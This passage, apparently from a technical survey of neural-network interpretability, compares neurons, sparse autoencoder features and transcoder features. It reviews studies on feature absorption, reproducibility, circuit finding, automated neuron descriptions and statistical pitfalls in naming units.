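They also checked that the real model relies on feature 1085 to spell "short". The pattern this feature writes overlaps only about a fifth as much with the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's pattern does, but the feature activates about five times as strongly on "short", so its contribution is similar. Ablating it affected the model's spelling much more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its pattern, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

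They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and none of the autoencoders matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more absorption. The sparsest ones tended to have first-letter features that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while the least sparse tended to have features that missed few words but were often wrong when active. Absorption is a serious weakness in features used as warning signs. If it creates exceptions to a feature for deception, the feature's inactivity is poor evidence that the model isn't being deceptive, and the examples that activate the feature most strongly don't show what it misses.

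*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of these difficulties would remain even with perfect training. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs, and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. A ReLU unit divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, so it can isolate butterflies only if some flat boundary separates every butterfly from everything else. If the butterflies lie in the middle of the moths, no single unit can do this. Several units sometimes can, if an input counts as a butterfly only when all of them are active. The set of inputs that activates a unit is also a concept, whether or not people have a word for it, so a unit that responds to tigers and cars is polysemantic relative to English.

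### Training the same autoencoder twice

If learned features were the model's own units, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other so as to maximise the overall similarity. A pair counted as shared if both the directions that activate the two features and the patterns they write had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.)

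The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their 32,768 features for Pythia 160M, a small research model, but only 30 percent of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had good descriptions, such as "abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations", so a clear description does not show that a feature will reappear after retraining. The widely used TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, was less stable than the ReLU design.

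Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because these autoencoders had only 16,384 features and were compared using only the patterns that features write.

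The features that failed to reappear also mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing these unstable features did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They activated on about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable features, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. However, the unstable features of different runs occupied much the same region of the activation space, so the runs seem to divide a real region in different ways. As a precaution, anyone who wants to rely on a feature can train a second autoencoder and check whether the feature reappears.

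High scores on standard tests do not make this check unnecessary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which important parts keep their random starting values. One of these versions explained as much variance as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, and only 6 percent less than the fully trained version of its own design.

### Neurons with the weak activations removed

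Random baselines are a reason to run the same tests on neurons. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) did this for five language models in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, using SAEBench, a collection of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. In one condition, they kept only the ten most active neurons at each token and set the others to zero.

The table shows their results for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For the description score, a language model describes a unit and then predicts when it will activate, similar to the prediction test in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. For the other columns, one of the researchers looked at 50 randomly chosen units of each kind without knowing which kind was which. "Conceptual" means that the unit responded to something like a topic or a sentiment, and "superficial" that it responded to particular words, punctuation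 or digits.

| Unit | Description score | Conceptual | Superficial | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.71 | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Neurons, top ten per token | 0.77 | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.78 | 9 | 6 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 11 | 16 | 23 |

Removing the weak activations closed most of the gap between neurons and autoencoder features. For Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons' score likewise rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.82 for the features. Weak activations may therefore explain part of the neurons' poor results in earlier comparisons. However, a randomly initialised layer scored 0.68 on the same test, so all four numbers in the column are within about 0.1 of an untrained network's score.

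The human ratings come from one person and small samples, but they suggest that a unit chosen at random will often be unreadable. About half to three quarters of the units of each kind had no clear pattern. Transcoders had more readable units than the other kinds, mainly because they had more superficial ones.

In the same comparison, neurons showed almost no absorption, but the untrained network also showed almost none, so a low score does not mean that neurons track first letters well. Autoencoder features were better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession (0.17 against about 0.04), but Ye and colleagues describe this measure as highly unstable.

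### Finding 200 neurons for "is" and "are"

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, started from a behaviour instead of descriptions of units, and looked for the smallest set of units, called a circuit, that could account for it. Earlier studies had needed far fewer learned features than neurons to account for a behaviour, and Arora and colleagues traced most of the difference to how those studies had treated neurons.

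One problem with earlier comparisons was that they used the MLP's outputs to represent its neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer, and a matrix called the down-projection turns their activations into the 4,096 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Each of these outputs is a weighted sum of all 14,336 activations, so even a single active neuron will generally change all 4,096. The nonlinear function singles out the coordinates of the activations before the down-projection, so training is more likely to align concepts with them. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis, which the outputs lack. Switching to the activations before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

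The main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The parent" it should score "is" higher. The behaviour to explain is *m*, the model's raw score for the correct verb minus its raw score for the wrong one.

To choose the neurons, one has to estimate how much each contributes to *m*. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the slope of *m*. If the activation is 3 after "The parents" and 1 after "The parent", and *m* rises by 0.4 per unit of activation, the neuron's attribution score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. But the slope may change between 1 and 3. A method called integrated gradients therefore measures it at *n* points along the way and averages:

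score(*v*) = Δ*v* × (1/*n*) Σ ∂*m*/∂*v*.

With ten points, this takes ten backward passes, the computation that finds slopes, and the results can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which needs only one. RelP replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that has the same output on the sentence at hand, and takes the slope from this simplified model:

score(*v*) = Δ*v* × ∂*m*(simplified model)/∂*v*.

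The SiLU function in Llama's MLPs shows the benefit. It multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For an input of 2, the factor is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. The slope at that point is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP holds the factor fixed at 0.88 and gets 1.76, matching the output. It also holds the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation steps fixed, and where two quantities are multiplied together, it assigns half the credit to each.

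The researchers then took the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit *C* and tested it on the original model. In one run they kept the circuit and set everything else to its average. In another they set the circuit to its average and kept everything else, which is written C̄. With *M* for the intact model and ∅ for the model with everything set to its average, the two measures are

faithfulness = [*m*(C) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)],

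completeness = [*m*(C̄) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(M) − *m*(∅)],

where each *m* is an average over the test sentences. Suppose *m* is 5 for the intact model, 1 with everything averaged, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.4 with only the rest working. Then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. In spite of its name, completeness is best at zero, since that means the rest of the model cannot do the job without the circuit.

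On held-out sentences of four types, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 neurons per token. This is about as compact as circuits of autoencoder features, which had kept a small lead with integrated gradients. The neurons also did well when the researchers chose them without paired sentences, which matters because most real text has no counterpart to pair it with.

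This is strong evidence that the network uses the neurons, but it does not show that each one is readable. Two hundred neurons can together determine the verb even if no single one reliably indicates a plural subject.

### From Dallas to Austin

A second experiment comes closer to reading individual neurons. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced the neurons behind the answer in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5 percent of the total raw score of the five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Earlier work had found the same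 six groups among learned features in a different model.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see how the answer changed. Every group except "state" could change the model's top prediction, and the changes made sense. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. In a test on 50 questions of this kind, changing only the most influential "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

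The group names describe the neurons less precisely than the steering results might suggest. One "Dallas" neuron responds primarily to Houston, according to its automatic description, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The researchers also knew which six groups earlier work had found when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. On ordinary text, the "Dallas" neuron would often activate without any mention of Dallas. The experiment supports the claims that the model uses these neurons and that changing them can control its output, but showing that they reliably detect the named concepts would require error rates on other text.

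### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked in October 2026 what transcoders add to the neurons that a model already has. Their answer begins with gated MLPs, where each neuron's activation is a product:

a = s(g) × u,

where *g* and *u* are different weighted sums of the same input and s is a smooth relative of the ReLU. When *g* is large, s(g) is close to *g*, so the activation is roughly *gu*. A little algebra turns this into

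*gu* = ¼[(*u* + *g*)² − (*u* − *g*)²].

Large positive activations therefore occur when the sum *u* + *g* is large, and large negative ones when the difference *u* − *g* is large. With *g* = 3, for example, the activation is 9 when *u* = 3 and −9 when *u* = −3. Because the two sets of weights are nearly at right angles, the sum and the difference respond to nearly unrelated patterns in the input. One neuron can thus be strongly positive for one pattern and strongly negative for another, and will look polysemantic to anyone who ignores the sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski count such a neuron as two units, and keep only the few dozen strongest activations at each token.

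They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it closely matches one of these neurons in both the direction that activates it and the pattern it writes, which in practice means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 for each. The 13 published transcoders they examined are for models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and in most of them these features form a visibly separate cluster.

In most transcoders, neuron features are a small share of the features but account for a large share of the activations. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they made up about 7 percent of the features in the later half of the model but 53 percent of the activations. Across the 13 transcoders, with the 0.7 threshold, their share of activations in the later half ranged from 14 to 59 percent, with a median of 51. Their share was usually lower in the earlier half, and close to zero in the first few layers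 of Gemma 3 4B.

These figures help reconcile results that seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues found that only about 3 percent of the features in a transcoder for Gemma 2 2B closely matched a neuron, and Templeton and colleagues, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found few features that correlated with one. Both counted every feature equally, however rarely it was active. Neuron features are on average more than ten times as active as the others, so they are rare in the full list of features but common among those active on an ordinary sentence. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, Ye and colleagues used a stricter threshold, and Templeton and colleagues took their features from the residual stream.

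A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Raising the neuron's activation threshold gives nearly the same result. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the AUROC, the probability that the neuron's activation is higher in a random case where the feature is active than in a random case where it isn't. The median was at least 0.977, where 0.5 is chance.

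Neuron features were also the most likely to reappear after retraining. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 with different seeds. At 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the second run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. At a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, about half of them neuron features. A transcoder thirty times as large thus had little more than twice as many stable features, roughly as many as the layer's own 20,480 units, counting each neuron as two.

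Features that do not correspond to a single neuron can also be stable. An appendix reports on JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features reappeared in the second run, but only 13,000 features in total were neuron features. More than 50,000 stable features therefore matched no single neuron, and the paper does not explain what they are. Google's published Gemma Scope transcoders use the JumpReLU design, so the lack of a matching neuron is not enough reason to dismiss one of their features.

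### Prediction against reconstruction

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced the MLPs in several models, once with transcoders and once with the MLPs' own strongest neurons. They measured reconstruction error, which is the difference between the replacement's output and the original MLP's output, and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the replacement shifts the model's next-token probabilities. Deleting the weak neurons without any other change did badly on both measures. When the researchers also trained a linear map to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the neurons had lower KL than the transcoders in every model, though the transcoders still had lower reconstruction error in most cases.

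So part of what a transcoder reconstructs seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. But the neurons needed a fitted correction to do better than the transcoders, so this wasn't a clean comparison between the original model and an approximation of it. The Gemma Scope transcoders did better in another test of this kind, when the researchers traced the influences behind individual predictions. At the sizes people normally use, the transcoders accounted for more of the total influence than an equal number of neurons.

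A different measure supports the same conclusion as KL. For any input, it compares how each output of an MLP would respond to a small change in each component of that input with how the transcoder's outputs would respond. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached only 0.05.

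Transcoders have their clearest advantage over single neurons with narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", with test texts that included each word without its partner. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, single transcoder features had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for single neurons. On 113 ordinary classification tasks, such as sentiment and toxicity, though, the best single neuron was on average a better detector than the best single transcoder feature in every model tested. For Gemma 3 4B, the neuron was better on 70 tasks, worse on 18 and tied on the rest.

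The neurons' scores look respectable, but the text that activates these neurons most strongly does not contain the phrases they were chosen to detect. For each phrase, the researchers took the unit that detected it best and found the text in a large web collection that activated this unit most. That text contained the phrase in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and 0.0 percent for neurons. A neuron may do well on the test because it is a little more active on "social security" than on "social" or "security" alone, even though it is most active on something else entirely. Anyone who read it as a sign of "social security" would then be wrong when it was most active.

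The 75.6 percent result comes from one transcoder and may not carry over to others. The best result for Qwen 3 4B was 21.7 percent, and a plain TopK transcoder for the same model reached only 2.6 percent. Neurons may also improve as models change. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs, so the model can have far more neurons in total. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, neurons matched the phrase in 20.1 percent of cases.

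### Which unit to read first

For most purposes, neurons in the later half of a model are the units to start with, split by sign and read only at high activations. They need no extra training, have no reconstruction error, and are the same for anyone using the same model. For example, the highest listed activations of neuron 7312 in layer 41 of Gemma 3 27B, between about 13 and 23, are all for "apology", "apologies" and "apologize". The neuron also makes the model more likely to produce those words.

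Learned features are a better choice than neurons when weak activations matter. In one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests, a language model was given ten texts for each of two units and had to decide which unit another text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range. Learned features also lose some precision when they activate weakly. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Learned features are also the better choice for early layers and for narrow concepts such as a particular phrase. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders in mixture-of-experts models, because a transcoder would have to be impractically large to have several features for every neuron.

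Anyone who chooses a learned feature should check whether it reappears in a second training run. They should also test it on specific cases of the concept as well as typical ones, because absorption affects the specific cases. If labelled examples are available, a linear probe on the whole layer may well detect the concept better than any single unit.

Even late in a model, some concepts have no neuron of their own. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and all three also respond to unrelated things. A transcoder for the same layer has features that each combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not certain that the model itself uses these combinations as units, but the features are clearly easier to read than any of the three neurons as a sign that the model is processing the colour red.

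## Finding candidate units and naming what they respond to

After choosing between neurons and learned features, a researcher has to find the right unit among hundreds of thousands and work out what it responds to. Some methods start from a unit and name what it responds to, while others start from a concept and search for a unit that responds to it. Searching from a concept always returns a best candidate, even if no unit in the network matches the concept well.

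### Top examples and synthesised images

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and look at the ten or twenty that activate the unit most. If these all show butterflies, "butterfly" becomes the candidate name. This works for any unit in any network, but the name depends on one person's judgement of a tiny share of the data.

In image networks, researchers can also synthesise an input that strongly activates a unit. They start from noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeat. The method needs no dataset, and the picture can isolate a pattern that never appears alone in a photograph. But people learn less about a unit from these pictures than from natural images. In one kind of test, participants see nine images that activate a unit strongly and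 nine that hardly activate it, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) uses natural images because synthesised ones had done consistently worse in these tests.

OpenAI used both methods on CLIP, and the results are probably the best argument for naming single units. *Multimodal neurons* reports that the Spider-Man neuron responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero, whether in costume or drawn. These inputs look nothing like one another, so a shared colour or texture cannot explain the response. The researchers could readily interpret most of the neurons they examined in one large version of CLIP, including neurons for emotions, art styles and famous people. For some neurons, Goh, Olah and colleagues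 (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to see how the mix of categories changes with the level of activation. This is much better evidence than a row of top images, and it showed that some neurons behave quite differently at medium and strong activations.

Even the names researchers gave CLIP's neurons are incomplete. Neuron 1330, the "finance" neuron, responds to piggy banks but also to the string "$$$", and OpenAI exploited this to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. The "Middle East" neuron is also associated with terrorism. CLIP can often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but the researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one.

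### Labels from a fixed list

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a dataset in which people had already marked where each of 1,197 concepts appears, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel of a convolutional network, the method finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the dataset. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the image, marks everything above that level, and compares the marked area with the area of each concept. The measure of agreement is intersection over union:

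IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one),

with both areas added up over the dataset. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label, and the channel counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

This cut-off is lower than the word "detector" suggests. Suppose a channel marks 1,000 pixels, butterflies cover another 1,000, and the two areas share 77. The IoU is 77/1,923, or just over 0.04, so the channel qualifies even though 92 percent of the pixels it marks are not butterfly. But a good unit can also have a low IoU. If a concept covers 5 percent of the pixels and the channel marks only 0.5 percent, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, even when every marked pixel is correct.

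Bau and colleagues also took units that people had already found interpretable and asked raters whether the labels described each unit's 15 most activating images. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, partly because the dataset had few suitable words for simple colours and textures. Raters saw only the top images, so their ratings don't show whether the labels also fit images that activate the units less strongly.

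Another experiment tested whether it makes sense to name single channels. The researchers randomly rotated the space of the last layer's 256 channels, which mixes the channels but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. In this layer, at least, the network's own units are much easier to name than arbitrary mixtures of them.

Network Dissection can only choose names from a fixed list. It labelled one unit in a scene classifier "bullring", but Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields. Their method combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT, repeatedly extending the ten best formulas by one concept and keeping the ten best results. Going from one concept to ten raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.17 for this unit, and from 0.059 to 0.099 on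 average over all 512 units in the layer. Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, so part of that increase would occur even for a meaningless unit.

A person still has to interpret the formulas. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", three things that all have vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69 percent responded to a meaningful combination, while 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things. Because their search discards formulas along the way, it can miss the best one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU, though that formula is still only the best fit to the available labels.

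### Starting from the concept

Sparse probing starts with a concept and searches for neurons that respond to it. It trains a linear probe, limited to a few neurons or just one, to distinguish inputs that contain the concept from inputs that don't. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) uses the single-neuron version as a baseline. For each neuron, this baseline fits a curve that converts the neuron's activation into a probability that the concept is present, then keeps the neuron whose probabilities best match the labels.

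This method gives the researcher a neuron for a concept they chose, so they don't have to invent a name, but they are assuming that the name is right. If the concept is butterflies and the examples without butterflies are all pictures of cars, the best neuron may respond to any insect, or to flowers. The method also returns a neuron for every concept, even when none fits well, so how well the neuron fits matters more than which neuron it is.

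### Descriptions by language model

People cannot inspect every neuron in a language model, so researchers have used other language models to do it. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 describes each neuron based on excerpts that activate it strongly, then uses the description to predict the neuron's activations. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method needs no list of concepts, and it produces both a name for the neuron and a measure of how well the name fits. Templeton and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to learned features.

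OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting. Later systems often use a cheaper test called detection, in which a model only has to judge whether a text would activate the unit. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), one such system, which also uses open-source models, reduces the cost by a factor of about 150. Cheap scoring makes it practical to name every unit in a model, but people will then check few of the names.

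### One neuron, three names

A unit's most activating examples can suggest clear but unrelated names in different datasets. For neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, the top questions from the website Quora are about what a song means. The top Wikipedia sentences begin with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". The top sentences from a collection of novels describe people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets.

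Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this neuron is typical. They gave annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained those with the highest activation along a random direction in the same space, and some contained randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-direction sets and 14 percent of the random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

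The apparent patterns come mostly from the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction means nothing. The results also depended on the annotator, since one found 23 patterns in 40 sets and another found 40 in 25.

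It is less clear how far this applies to other neurons. The "neurons" in the study are coordinates of the last layer's output, which lack the privileged basis of MLP neurons, so it is not so surprising that random directions did equally well there. In AlexNet, a random rotation destroyed most of the matches. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons chosen because they promote one particular next token are less vulnerable. Its top prompts for each neuron also came from at least two kinds of text, a sensible precaution for any unit.

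Some directions in BERT have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs, which is still far more than chance would give. A researcher with one dataset could not have told these pairs from the rest.

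### From description to prediction

A good description should predict when the neuron is active. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether descriptions do this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, another language model wrote sentences containing words that fit the description. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether those strings fit the description.

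The neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50 percent of the strings that activated them fit the descriptions. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of normal usage for a detector.) The neuron for "days of the week", for example, was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The real pairs of descriptions and neurons scored 0.56 on a combination of the two figures, while random pairs scored zero, so the descriptions do contain information. But they are much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

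The original score is easy to satisfy because it uses only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005.

The mistake therefore goes unnoticed about 99.5 percent of the time. Testing the description on sentences that contain "2001" would reveal it at once.

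Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions as causal claims. GPT-2 XL continues "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from that sentence into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They copied activations this way for sets of neurons, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, with a modest advantage only for numbers.

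The researchers did much better when they chose neurons whose activations correlated with the concept on the test inputs. In the first layer, the best-correlated 20 percent of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The descriptions therefore missed more influential neurons, so their failure does not show that the year is spread across too many neurons for any description to work. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour in these tasks, although Arora and colleagues later found one in Llama 3.1 8B that often did.

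Part of the problem is that ordinary language is imprecise. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a response to a question mark would count for or against that description. It is best to write down which borderline cases belong to the concept before using a named unit.

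### Below the top activations

Most naming methods use only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested how much this omits. They set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero and measured the change in accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the absolute changes in order from the most activating image to the least.

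| Images, most activating first | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but there are so few that together they account for very little. This is a problem because weaker activations often have a different meaning. Neuron 136 in one of the last layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones. "Snow" may be an adequate name for someone who reads the neuron only above a high threshold, but it does not describe most of what the neuron contributes to the network's answers.

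There are two ways to describe what a neuron responds to across its whole range of activation. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives each part of that range its own logical formula. Oikarinen and Weng find the resulting 15 concepts per neuron hard to understand, and use a weighted sum instead. For neuron 136, the sum begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the image contains that object.

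In ResNet-50, activations predicted from these sums had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations on new images, compared with 0.12 for predictions from Network Dissection's labels. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the channel's activations with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the network. On a scale where 0 means no better than always predicting the average and 1 means perfect, the sums scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02. Even the best of these descriptions therefore left out most of what the later layers use.

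### Checking the scores

Since these failures came to light, several groups have tested the scoring methods themselves. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes two sanity checks, which test whether the score falls when some of a concept's correct labels are removed and when wrong ones are added. Both are needed because a score can pass one and fail the other. If the score is the share of top examples that fit the description, changing the description from "butterfly" to "animal" cannot lower it, since every butterfly is an animal. If the score is instead the share of labelled butterflies that activate the unit, deleting half of the labels at random will leave it about the same. IoU passes both checks. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly, halving or doubling the labelled area lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5.

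The details of the procedure also affect the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the wording of the description. These choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than differences between autoencoders. The study covers learned features, but researchers score neurons in much the same way, so comparing scores from papers with different procedures is risky.

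Test data can also contain structural shortcuts that, as *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) shows, make it possible to score well while ignoring the description. Feldhus and Kopf also worry that a high score based on GPT-4's predictions may owe more to GPT-4's skill than to the description. A simple control is to give the scorer a description of some other unit, as Huang and colleagues did with their random pairings, to measure how much of the score does not depend on the correct description.

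### Three hundred and forty-eight neurons by chance

Even a sound score can mislead if a researcher applies it to enough candidates. Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons. Suppose none of them has anything to do with butterflies, and a researcher tests them all and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand tests. About 348 neurons will pass. Because many neurons have similar activations, these false discoveries will tend to cluster, which can make them look more convincing but doesn't change their expected number.

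The best candidate can also have a high correlation by chance when there are few test images. Among that many independent random neurons, the highest correlation would typically be above 0.4 with 100 test images, half of them showing butterflies, and below 0.05 with 10,000.

The standard correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false discovery below 5 percent across the neurons in Gemma 3 4B would require a p-value below about 0.00000014 for each neuron. Searching for a thousand concepts instead of one makes the threshold a thousand times stricter. A simpler safeguard is to pick a handful of neurons using one half of the data and test only those on the other half. This removes the bias from selecting the best-scoring neurons, but it does not help if both halves share the same quirk, as two halves of the Quora questions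 would.

### Grandmother cells in hospital records

Knauer and Rodner built the correction into their search. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and had it predict four outcomes from emergency department records, including whether a patient would be admitted to hospital. The concepts were diagnostic codes, which at the broadest level fall into 24 groups, such as transport accidents. The "neurons" were the 192 numbers that each of the model's 12 layers outputs, or 2,304 in all.

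For each neuron and concept, they first calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis. They then ranked the neurons. If *q* is the share of neurons with at least as much information about the concept as this one, the neuron's saliency is

surprisal = −log *q*.

For the top-ranked neuron, *q* is 1/2,304 and the surprisal is 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all concepts. A neuron that stands out only for transport accidents has a selectivity near 1 for that concept.

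To judge these values, one needs their null distributions, which describe how they would vary if no neuron had a special link to any concept. In that case a neuron's rank is arbitrary, so *q* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number follows an exponential distribution. When one divides one of *C* independent exponential values by the sum of all of them, the chance of getting at least *s* is

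(1 − *s*)^(*C* − 1).

With 24 concepts and a selectivity of 0.30, this gives 0.7²³, or about 0.0003. That would be strong evidence from a single test, but the search ran 110,592 tests (2,304 neurons × 24 concepts × 2 measures). Multiplying by the number of tests gives about 30, so the corrected p-value is capped at 1. Saliency alone can never be significant after this correction, because even the top-ranked neuron has a *q* of 1/2,304, which the correction raises to 48. Selectivity therefore effectively decides what is significant, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge.

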